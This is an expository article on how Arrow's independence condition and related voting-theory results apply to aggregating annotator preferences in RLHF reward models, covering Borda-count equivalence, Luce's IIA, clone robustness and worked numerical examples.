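# Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives and the aggregation of human feedback in RLHF

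## Arrow's condition, his theorem and the reward model

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on voting rules. In the version the economist Kenneth Arrow set out in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), a rule meets the condition if its collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individual voters rank those two. Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet this condition along with a few others that look just as harmless. The result founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

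Researchers now also apply the condition to AI language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to raise a score learned from those comparisons. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a procedure that turns their conflicting judgments into a single score is a voting rule, even if its designers didn't think of it as one.

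### From choices to a reward

RLHF starts from a prompt and a language model that can answer it in many ways. Developers sample pairs of responses, show each pair to an annotator and record which response the annotator prefers. They then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of one response beating another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

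P(y beats z) = 1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a one-half chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 in reward raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting means looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), each recorded choice adds log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) to a total, and training makes that total as small as it can.

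The last step trains the policy, the language model that produces the responses, to earn a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Which response gets the higher reward therefore matters a good deal, even when the gap is small. If β is 10, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e^5, or roughly 150.

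Now suppose that 60% of annotators firmly prefer y to z and 40% firmly prefer z. The best fit gives y a lead of about 0.4. It would give y exactly the same lead if there were only one annotator, who wavered and picked y six times out of ten. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual reading of such data: annotators are interchangeable, and conflict between them is noise around a common truth. That reading works when annotators mostly agree. When the 40% really do hold another view, the reward is a compromise between the two camps, and one can ask which voting rule produced it. (With ideal data it is the Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.)

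### What Arrow asked of a voting rule

In Arrow's framework, a preference profile lists every annotator's ranking of the responses, and an aggregation rule turns that profile into one collective ranking. Real annotators never supply a profile, since each of them sees only a few pairs from a practically endless supply of responses. The profile represents how they would rank all the responses if asked. This is a generous idealisation, but missing data is unlikely to fix a rule that fails with complete data.

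The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that has since become standard:

- Every profile is allowed. The rule has to work whatever rankings the annotators turn out to have.
- The output is complete and transitive. It compares any two options, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
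- Independence: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- There is no dictator, meaning no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow originally derived unanimity instead of assuming it. His 1950 proof used independence and two other conditions, that raising an option in people's rankings never lowers it in the collective ranking and that no collective preference is fixed before anyone votes.

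The obvious candidate for a rule that meets the whole list is pairwise majority voting, which puts x above y if more people prefer x to y than the reverse. A small case from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, is enough to sink it. Three annotators rank the answers red, blue and green:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | R | G | B |
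| 2nd | B | R | G |
| 3rd | G | B | R |

Ana and Bob prefer R to B, so R beats B by two votes to one. By the same margin, B beats G with the votes of Ana and Carla, and G beats R with the votes of Bob and Carla. Each result depends only on the votes on that pair, so independence holds. But the results are not transitive, because R is above B, B is above G, and G is above R. This is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in a work published in 1785.

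No reward model can reproduce the cycle, because no three numbers satisfy r(R) > r(B) > r(G) > r(R). If all three pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers the same reward. It therefore predicts that either answer in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, although the actual preferences split two to one in every pair.

### Why no rule meets all five conditions

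Arrow's theorem generalises the failure: with three or more options, no aggregation rule whatsoever satisfies all five conditions.

A common proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By unanimity, the group of all voters is decisive for every pair. The proof narrows this group down to one person who is still decisive for every pair.

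The proof first needs a lemma that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y, meaning that it gets its way even when everybody outside it disagrees. Suppose also that its members rank x first, y next and a third option z last, while everybody outside ranks y above both x and z. The collective ranking then puts x above y because the group is decisive, and y above z by unanimity, so it puts x above z by transitivity. The outsiders can rank x and z in either order, and by independence the collective ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two, so the group is decisive for x over z. If the members instead rank z, x, y, and the outsiders put both z and y above x, the same reasoning makes the group decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps shows that the group is decisive for every pair.

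The next step is to shrink the decisive group, using the three rankings from the majority cycle. We split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts, then give one part Ana's ranking, the other part Bob's, and everyone outside the group Carla's. The whole group ranks R above B, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking places G below R, then Ana's part has won R over G against the opposition of everyone else. If it places G level with R or higher, then G is above B, and Bob's part has won G over B against everyone else. In either case, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair, and by the lemma that group is decisive on all pairs. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

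Both steps depend mainly on independence. It extends the social ranking of a pair in one contrived profile to every profile in which each voter ranks that pair the same way. Without it, a group that prevails in the contrived profile might not prevail in the others.

Arrow's theorem applies to reward models because scores always give a complete and transitive ranking. If annotators may hold any views and no single annotator dictates the result, a method that always returns scores must violate either unanimity or independence. Standard reward fitting, given ideal data, violates independence.

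One way to escape the theorem without changing the scores is to restrict the preferences annotators may have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Duncan Black's 1948 result on single-peaked preferences. Suppose annotators disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each likes answers less the further they are from their ideal length in either direction. With an odd number of such annotators, pairwise majority voting always gives a consistent ranking and satisfies independence. Preferences are unlikely to fit this pattern when annotators disagree about tone, politics and caution all at once.

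### Three conditions with one name

At least three different conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA), and many arguments about RLHF depend on distinguishing them.

Arrow's independence keeps the options fixed and lets the rankings change. For an aggregation rule F and any two profiles p and p′:

If every annotator orders x and y the same way in p as in p′, then F(p) and F(p′) order x and y the same way.

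Stability under removal keeps the rankings fixed and lets the options change. Here C(S) is the option that a rule chooses from a set S:

If C(S) = x and z is some other option in S, then C(S without z) = x.

This is what many writers on elections mean by IIA. Darlington (2017), for instance, says a voting system violates IIA if the winner may change when officials recount the votes after a loser drops out.

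Luce's independence, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, concerns probabilities of choice. For any two menus S and T that both contain x and y:

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T).

An annotator who picks R twice as often as B when only those two are on offer should still pick R twice as often as B when G is added. If G then takes a quarter of the choices, R gets half and B a quarter. This condition describes how a chooser behaves, and it can be true or false of a single person. It involves no electorate or collective ranking.

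Neither Arrow's independence nor stability under removal implies the other. A rule that copies Ana's ranking when three answers are on the list and Carla's when only two are satisfies Arrow's independence on either list, since copying one person's ranking always does. Yet in the example above it chooses R from the full list and B once the losing answer, G, is removed. Conversely, if developers train a reward model once and never retrain it, deleting a response from the menu leaves every other score unchanged, so the best remaining response stays best. The scores may still violate Arrow's independence. Retraining the model without the deleted response, however, can reorder the rest.

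Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow, who motivated the condition with a story about an election in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Voters submit ranked lists of the candidates, and then one candidate dies. Arrow argued that the officials should delete the dead candidate's name and use the order of the remaining ones, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. The voters' rankings stay the same in this story while an option disappears, so it illustrates stability under removal.

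A numerical example in the 1950 paper has the same flaw. Three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place, then 3, 2 and 1. Two voters have the order x, y, z, w, and the third has z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z has 8. If y is deleted, x and z tie, but again only the set of candidates has changed. The example is easy to repair by keeping y on the ballot and having the first two voters move it to last place. Then x and z tie with 10 points each. This change in the collective ranking of x and z violates the condition Arrow wrote down, because no voter has changed their order of the two.

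Scholars disagree about whether Arrow's example of the dead candidate fits his formal condition. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, says the two are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more cautiously that the example apparently misses its mark. It cites Bengt Hansson's 1973 argument that Arrow mistook one condition for another, and notes that Bordes and Tideman disagreed in 1991. The text of Arrow's 1950 paper supports the critics. A page after the example, Arrow remarks that the independence condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives, and that a different condition, which requires a collective ordering, governs what happens when the set varies.

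Paramesh Ray addressed this confusion in a short note in *Econometrica* in 1973. Blin credits Ray with clarifying how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology, including Luce's. Half a century later, the senses are still confused. Maura-Rivero and colleagues first describe IIA in terms of the "presence or absence" of a third alternative, but their formal definition keeps the alternatives fixed and varies the rankings.

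### Reasons to want Arrow's independence

The condition is appealing in RLHF because whether one answer to a medical question is better than another should depend on those two answers and what people think of them, not on what the same people think of a third answer that the model happened to produce during data collection. Which third answers appear is an accident of sampling, much like the date of a candidate's death.

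Arrow's condition allows people to learn from a third option. Blin retells a case from Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who prefers steak to spaghetti, notices lobster on the menu, takes it as a sign of a good kitchen and orders spaghetti instead. An annotator might likewise change their ranking of two responses after seeing a third that exposes an error in one of them. The condition permits the collective ranking of the pair to change in such a case because an individual's ranking of it has changed.

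Blin's own argument for the condition is about honest voting. If the group's ranking of x and y depends on where voters place z, a voter can help x by misreporting their opinion of z. Condorcet raised this objection to the Borda count, and Borda is supposed to have replied, "My system is only for honest men". Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that with three or more options, only dictatorial voting procedures are immune to such misreporting, and Satterthwaite linked this immunity to unanimity and independence. The argument is probably weaker for hired annotators, who have little to gain from steering a model, than for members of the public whose ratings are used in training.

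Arrow later offered another defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines: nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, so collective choices should not rest on them. This justifies ignoring responses that no annotator saw, but not a third response that annotators compared with the other two, since the dataset contains those judgments. Gerry Mackie illustrates the difference with the American presidential election of 2000. Opinions about Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Arrow's condition excludes opinions about Nader just as strictly.

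Mackie's objection seems right, though limited. Where people rank a third answer can be evidence of how much they care about the difference between the other two, and a rule that meets Arrow's independence condition must ignore that evidence. Maskin (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* and argues that a weaker condition would be enough to stop a third candidate from spoiling an election.

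## 2023: does RLHF violate independence or assume it?

In October 2023, Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* applied Arrow's theorem and a second impossibility theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, to RLHF. That December, one group of researchers proved that reward fitting follows a voting rule that violates independence, and another group blamed RLHF's failures on assuming independence. Both are right, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups use "independence" to mean different conditions.

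### What Mishra's argument establishes

Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule treats all annotators equally and lets them align a model. From Sen's theorem, he concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

Arrow's theorem doesn't support the first conclusion as worded. Many voting rules treat annotators equally, including the Borda count and pairwise majority voting. The theorem shows that each of them violates some other condition for some set of rankings, but not that this will happen with the annotators a company hires, or that the resulting model will serve anyone badly if it does.

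Mishra's argument that the choice of voting rule matters is stronger. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first-place votes, but if output 3 is eliminated and its votes pass to those annotators' second choice, output 1 wins with 55%. Two companies with identical annotators could therefore train different models by using different voting rules, and Mishra asks developers to publish their rule alongside the model.

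Sen's theorem doesn't use independence. Sen supposed that at least two people should each get to decide between two options on some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. No rule can guarantee this for every possible set of preferences and also satisfy unanimity. Mishra illustrates the conflict with three outputs about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, or the question is complicated. The rankings in the paper don't produce the conflict, because "not fascist" respects both annotators' rights and unanimity, but slightly different rankings do. Suppose Dana ranks the outputs complicated, fascist, not fascist, and Eli ranks them fascist, not fascist, complicated. If Dana decides between "complicated" and "fascist", then "fascist" is out. If Eli decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", then "complicated" is out. Both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist",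 so unanimity rules out "not fascist", the only output left.

This result also concerns some possible set of preferences, but Mishra infers from it that any model built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". That conclusion would require evidence about actual users. A shared model's description of a political party is also not much like the colour of a bedroom wall, so it is unclear why one annotator should have a private right over it.

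### Whether Arrow's theorem applies to RLHF

Other researchers doubt that theorems about elections carry over to RLHF so easily. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that voters in an election usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator compares only a few of them, and few annotators see any given response. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that Arrow's formal conditions "do not transfer directly", because they concern rankings of discrete options, while RLHF optimises a continuous reward.

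Arrow's theorem still applies to RLHF despite most of these differences. It holds for three or more options, so it applies even when the supply of responses is unlimited. It also applies when the reward is continuous, because a continuous reward still ranks responses and the theorem is about rankings.

A better objection is that comparisons are sparse. With little data, the scores depend partly on which people happened to see which pairs, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover results that depend on chance. But this effect averages out as comparisons accumulate. If the model is flexible enough, its scores come to depend only on people's preferences and on how often each response appears in the data, which makes it an ordinary voting rule for a given mix of responses.

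The same reasoning applies to datasets with one annotator per pair. A single label can't show that 40% of people would have chosen the other response, but the training loss is a sum over many pairs. If developers assign annotators at random, the expected loss is the same as if everyone had labelled every pair.

The one objection that still holds is that the theory describes an idealised reward model. A real one is a neural network, and its score for one response constrains its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward with too restricted a form can rank y below z even when every annotator prefers y. This violates unanimity, which the idealised fit satisfies.

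Dai and Fleisig also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input is hopeless, because the properties a voting rule should have depend on the decision being made. That seems right, and it makes knowing exactly which rule RLHF follows more useful.

### Why reward fitting is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule. They study "hidden context", anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their opening example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which does great harm to the few who need it.

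Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons, draw both responses in each pair independently from a candidate distribution D, and can give every response whatever score fits best. The average loss is then

L(r) = −E[p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z drawn from D.

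If the score r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)].

At the minimum this must be zero for every y, or a small adjustment would reduce the loss further. Therefore

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[p(y, z)].

The right-hand side is how often y beats a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. (A response drawn against itself counts as half a win.) The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that win rate. So the fitted model matches each response's overall win rate, but not necessarily the result of any particular pair.

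The last step is to show that the scores rank responses in the same order as the win rates. The function f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))] gives the predicted win rate of a response with score t. Since σ is increasing, f is too. Each response's Borda count equals f of its score, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and find the ranking theorem in nearly this form in a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this mathematics to RLHF and checked it in a small simulation. They numbered the options from 0 to 1 and used a hidden coin flip to decide whether the value of every option above 0.8 was high or zero. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the options' average value.

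### Five annotators and a third response

The Borda count violates Arrow's independence, so reward fitting does too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five annotators and three responses. Two annotators rank the responses R, G, B, and the other three rank them B, R, G. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, so R scores 7, B scores 6 and G scores 2. R wins, although three annotators prefer B to R.

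If all pairs come up equally often, the fitted rewards put R about 0.31 above B, and B about 1.24 above G. They imply these predictions:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R against B | 40% | 58% |
| R against G | 100% | 82% |
| B against G | 60% | 78% |

R's actual win rates, 40% against B and 100% against G, average 70%, and so do the rates the model predicts. The model can't match both rates and also fit the comparison between B and G. If it scored R just below B and both far above G, it would predict that B nearly always beats G, but 40% of annotators prefer G. The best fit therefore scores R slightly above B, even though only 40% of annotators prefer R to B. Later training can magnify even this small lead.

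Now suppose that the two annotators who like R best move G from second place to last. All five still hold the same view of R against B. The scores become 8 for B, 7 for R and 0 for G, so B overtakes R, and this is a violation of Arrow's independence. (With G last on every list, the plain fit has no finite solution, because a lower score for G always improves it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which restores a solution with B on top.)

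The example in reverse shows how annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the two annotators really rank the responses R, B, G, then B wins when they answer honestly. They can make R win by choosing G over B whenever the two are paired. Dai and Fleisig think such tactics matter less when the number of responses is very large.

One could defend the Borda count by saying that R is the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank B last. This is sometimes a good argument, but Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where it fails. For 60% of people, options a, b and c are worth 10, 3 and 2. For another 30% they are worth 0, 3 and 2, and for the last 10% they are worth 0, 1 and 2. Option a has by far the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for b, and 60% of people prefer it to b. If a and b were the only options, a would win the Borda count. Adding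 c makes b win, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c.

The Borda count depends on how often each response appears as well as on annotators' preferences. In the original five rankings, if R and B each make up a share q of the candidate distribution and G makes up a share g, R's Borda count is 0.5q + 0.4q + g, and B's is 0.6q + 0.5q + 0.6g. The difference is 0.4g − 0.2q, so R leads B when g is more than half of q. Since the three shares add up to 1, R wins only if G makes up more than 20% of the candidates.

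The same annotators with the same opinions therefore produce a reward model that favours R if the language model generates G a third of the time, and one that favours B if it generates G a tenth of the time. G's frequency is hard to defend as a basis for deciding between R and B. If G's share falls to zero, B wins by three votes to two, so a retrained reward model also violates stability under removal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the example in this second way, adding G to a contest that B had been winning.

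### Majority labels and exact fits

Developers could try to avoid the problem by using another voting rule, but pairwise data limit which rules they can use. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed solely from the share of people who prefer one option to the other in each pair.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already use an alternative, reducing the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. A 60–40 split is then treated as 100–0, and if all pairs are equally common, a response's Borda count becomes the number of rivals it beats by majority. Copeland's rule ranks options by that number. In the five-annotator example, it puts B first, with two wins to R's one.

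Copeland's rule must also violate Arrow's independence, because it always gives a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. In the earlier majority cycle between Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour has one win, so all three tie. If Bob moves G from first place to last, R beats both its rivals and rises above B, although nobody has changed their mind about R and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes newer loss functions that approximate Copeland's rule and other rules directly. Those that rank responses by score are still subject to Arrow's theorem.

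The ordinary fit causes no violation in one case, when the population's choices match the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Some set of rewards then reproduces every pairwise share, and fitting finds it. R scores above B exactly when more than half of people prefer R to B, whatever anyone thinks of G. This requirement is demanding because the odds for R against G must equal the odds for R against B times the odds for B against G. In the five-annotator example, the odds are 2 to 3 for R against B and 3 to 2 for B against G, so R and G should be evenly matched, but all five annotators prefer R to G.

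### The independence that RLHF assumes

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024; first version December 2023) argues that current methods can reward the wrong responses because they assume IIA. IIA here means Luce's independence, under which the ratio of two choice probabilities doesn't depend on the other options available. Standard reward models have this property because they make the probability of choosing a response proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The ratio for x and y is therefore e^(r(x) − r(y)), which doesn't depend on any other response.

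People's choices between texts violate Luce's independence, because different texts can mean the same thing. Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If "feline" joins the list, the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline", so the shares should be a half, a quarter and a quarter. Luce's independence requires "dog" and "cat" to keep equal shares, which gives each of the three words a third. The share for "dog" then falls from a half to a third, even though adding a synonym for "cat" doesn't change which animal anyone prefers.

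The assumption distorts the rewards when annotators choose from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and each annotator sees two of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. Supporters of the popular kind split evenly between its two responses, so the three responses receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. To match these shares, the fitted model gives the unpopular kind a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than the popular kind. If each annotator had seen one response of each kind, the model would have given the popular kind the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

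Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens. If the starting model produces the popular kind with probability ζ and annotators choose from k responses, then with enough data training drives the model towards the unpopular kind whenever the popular kind's support is below

(ζ − ζ^k)/(1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

This is the popular kind's average share of the sets that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so the majority wins. For sets of four with ζ = 0.8, it is about 66%, so 60% support isn't enough. A starting model that favours the popular kind makes the reversal more likely.

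They also tested the effect on a reward model built on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70%. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. On new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four did so less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to rate the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

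The result matches the theory. Three GPT-4 answers that split 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used only one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately lopsided sets of answers, so it shows that the failure can occur in a trained model but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might convert each choice from a larger set into several pairwise ones. This doesn't help in the three-response case if the chosen response counts as beating the two rejected ones. The unpopular response then beats a given popular one in 40% of the sets and loses to it in 30%, which gives the same gap of ln(4/3). Asking annotators to rank all three would help, because 60% of them would put both popular responses above the unpopular one. Still, Halpern and colleagues reported in 2026 that choosing the best of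 three responses can reveal much more about people's preferences than choosing between two, given a suitable model of how tastes vary.

A few methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response as that response's reward. If there are two kinds of response and 60% of people prefer the first, training makes each response of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each of the second. The first kind then gets 60% of the total probability if there are ten responses of each kind, but 13% if there are ten of the first and a hundred of the second. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

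They say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method, which trains a reward model on pairs. That fits their example, where people care only about which of two kinds a response belongs to. The pairwise choices match the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the fitted rewards follow the majority and adding a third response can't change them, even though the same people violate Luce's independence when they choose from three. The pairwise choices of the five annotators who rank R, G and B don't fit the model. Reward fitting assumes Luce's independence in both cases, but it violates Arrow's only in the second.

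## 2024: the proposal to weaken independence

In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley for a workshop on social choice and AI. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues drew on its discussions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.

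They conclude that independence is the condition of Arrow's theorem to relax. Any method that works from rankings has to weaken it, they say, "in order to avoid dictatorships, oligarchies and vetoers". Relaxing transitivity instead helps very little. If a collective ranking may leave x tied with y and y tied with z, yet put x above z, a rule that keeps independence and unanimity no longer needs a dictator, but it does need an oligarchy. This is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member can block a result alone. Even relaxing transitivity further tends to leave somebody with a veto. Reward models couldn't relax transitivity anyway, since scores are always transitive.

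Standard reward fitting already violates independence because it ranks responses as the Borda count does. The practical questions for RLHF are therefore which violations are tolerable and whether developers choose them knowingly.

### Making the voting rule a step in training

Conitzer and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, in which the voting rule is an explicit step. In the ranking version, developers show each set of responses to a jury instead of a single annotator. Every juror ranks the responses, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the result.

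The outcome depends on the reward model as well as the jury's rule, because the model has to reconcile the results from many small sets. If every set is a pair, any sensible rule selects the majority's choice, and a reward fitted to those choices follows Copeland's rule, whichever rule the developers intended. Juries probably have to rank fairly large sets before the choice of rule makes much difference.

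In the rating version, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. They then draw a large sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system affects, and choose a formula to combine the predicted ratings. If three people would rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. The median would stay at 6.

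A more radical version keeps the model that predicts people's ratings but skips fine-tuning the language model. For each prompt, the system generates many responses, uses the predicted ratings to simulate a representative panel's vote on the responses, and returns the winner.

All these versions leave open which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues show how much can depend on it with 23 voters and three options:

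| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, with 6. Four of those votes pass to A and two to B, so A beats B by 12 to 11, and the order is A, B, C. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, which leaves the order B, C, A.

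Each option wins under one of the three rules but loses head to head to another option. Arrow's independence gives no basis for choosing among the rules, since all three violate it. Weaker conditions can distinguish them, but the two most relevant to RLHF support different rules.

### Independence of clones

Nicolaus Tideman introduced the first of these conditions in 1987. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and a rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes which option outside the group wins, if any does. This is a limited form of stability under removal because it applies only to clones.

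Conitzer and colleagues illustrate independence of clones with a vote on where to have dinner. In the group, 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If only first choices count and the 52% divide evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins. Instant runoff avoids this because eliminating one floor passes its votes to the other. Ranked pairs is also independent of clones.

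Clones are common among language model responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each of which appears in many wordings, orders and lengths. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to catch. The number of near-copies reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as it reflects people's preferences.

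The Borda count is very sensitive to that number. In the earlier example of five annotators comparing R, B and G, R overtakes B once G makes up more than 20% of the candidates. Suppose the sample contains three wordings of R, three of B and one of G, all equally common, and annotators have no preference between wordings of the same answer. G's share is 14%, and B leads R with an average win rate of 56% to 53%. Adding one paraphrase of G raises its share to 25%, and R then leads B by 59% to 56%, although the paraphrase provides no information about R or B.

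Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proposed a repair. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards as little as one likes, and gives the two near-copies almost the same reward. They prove that the standard fit fails this test and that a weighted version passes it. The weighted loss is

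L_w(r) = −Σ w(y) w(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second term is a small penalty on large scores. The weight w(y) is the share of the whole response space that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response.

Suppose the response space is a square with sides of length 1, with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets about 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. If annotators' preferences change gradually across the space, as the proof assumes, the near-copy also wins about as often as the original, and the loss stays almost the same.

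The weighted fit still violates Arrow's independence because it ranks responses by a Borda count, with each response's share of the space replacing its frequency in the sample. In the example, R wins if wordings of G fill a third of the space, however rarely the model produces G, and B wins if they fill a tenth. Developers therefore have to decide which embedding to use, how to measure distance in it and where the space ends. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to those decisions. Other people can at least inspect them, which they can't do with an accident of sampling.

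Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the data, descriptions about art did. With the weighted fit, adding the near-copies hardly changed the averages. The response space was a unit cube in the embedding's many dimensions. Most of that cube probably corresponds to no text anyone would write, though other choices of space gave similar results. The experiment used one prompt and deliberately distinct topics, and the researchers drew no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

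### Counting the options in between

Maskin proposes a different weakening, and it favours the Borda count. Under modified independence, the collective ranking of x and y must stay the same between two profiles if every voter

- ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
- ranks the same number of other options between x and y in both.

Arrow's condition has only the first clause. When two of the five annotators moved G from between R and B to last place, B overtook R, which Arrow's condition forbids. Modified independence permits it, because the number of responses those two annotators placed between R and B fell from one to none.

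Modified independence is still strong enough to prevent spoilers. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, in that order, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If only first choices count, Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins. Nobody ranks Rubio between the other two before or after the move, so under modified independence the winner should not switch from Trump to Kasich. The condition therefore rules out first-choice voting, and it rules out instant runoff for much the same reason.

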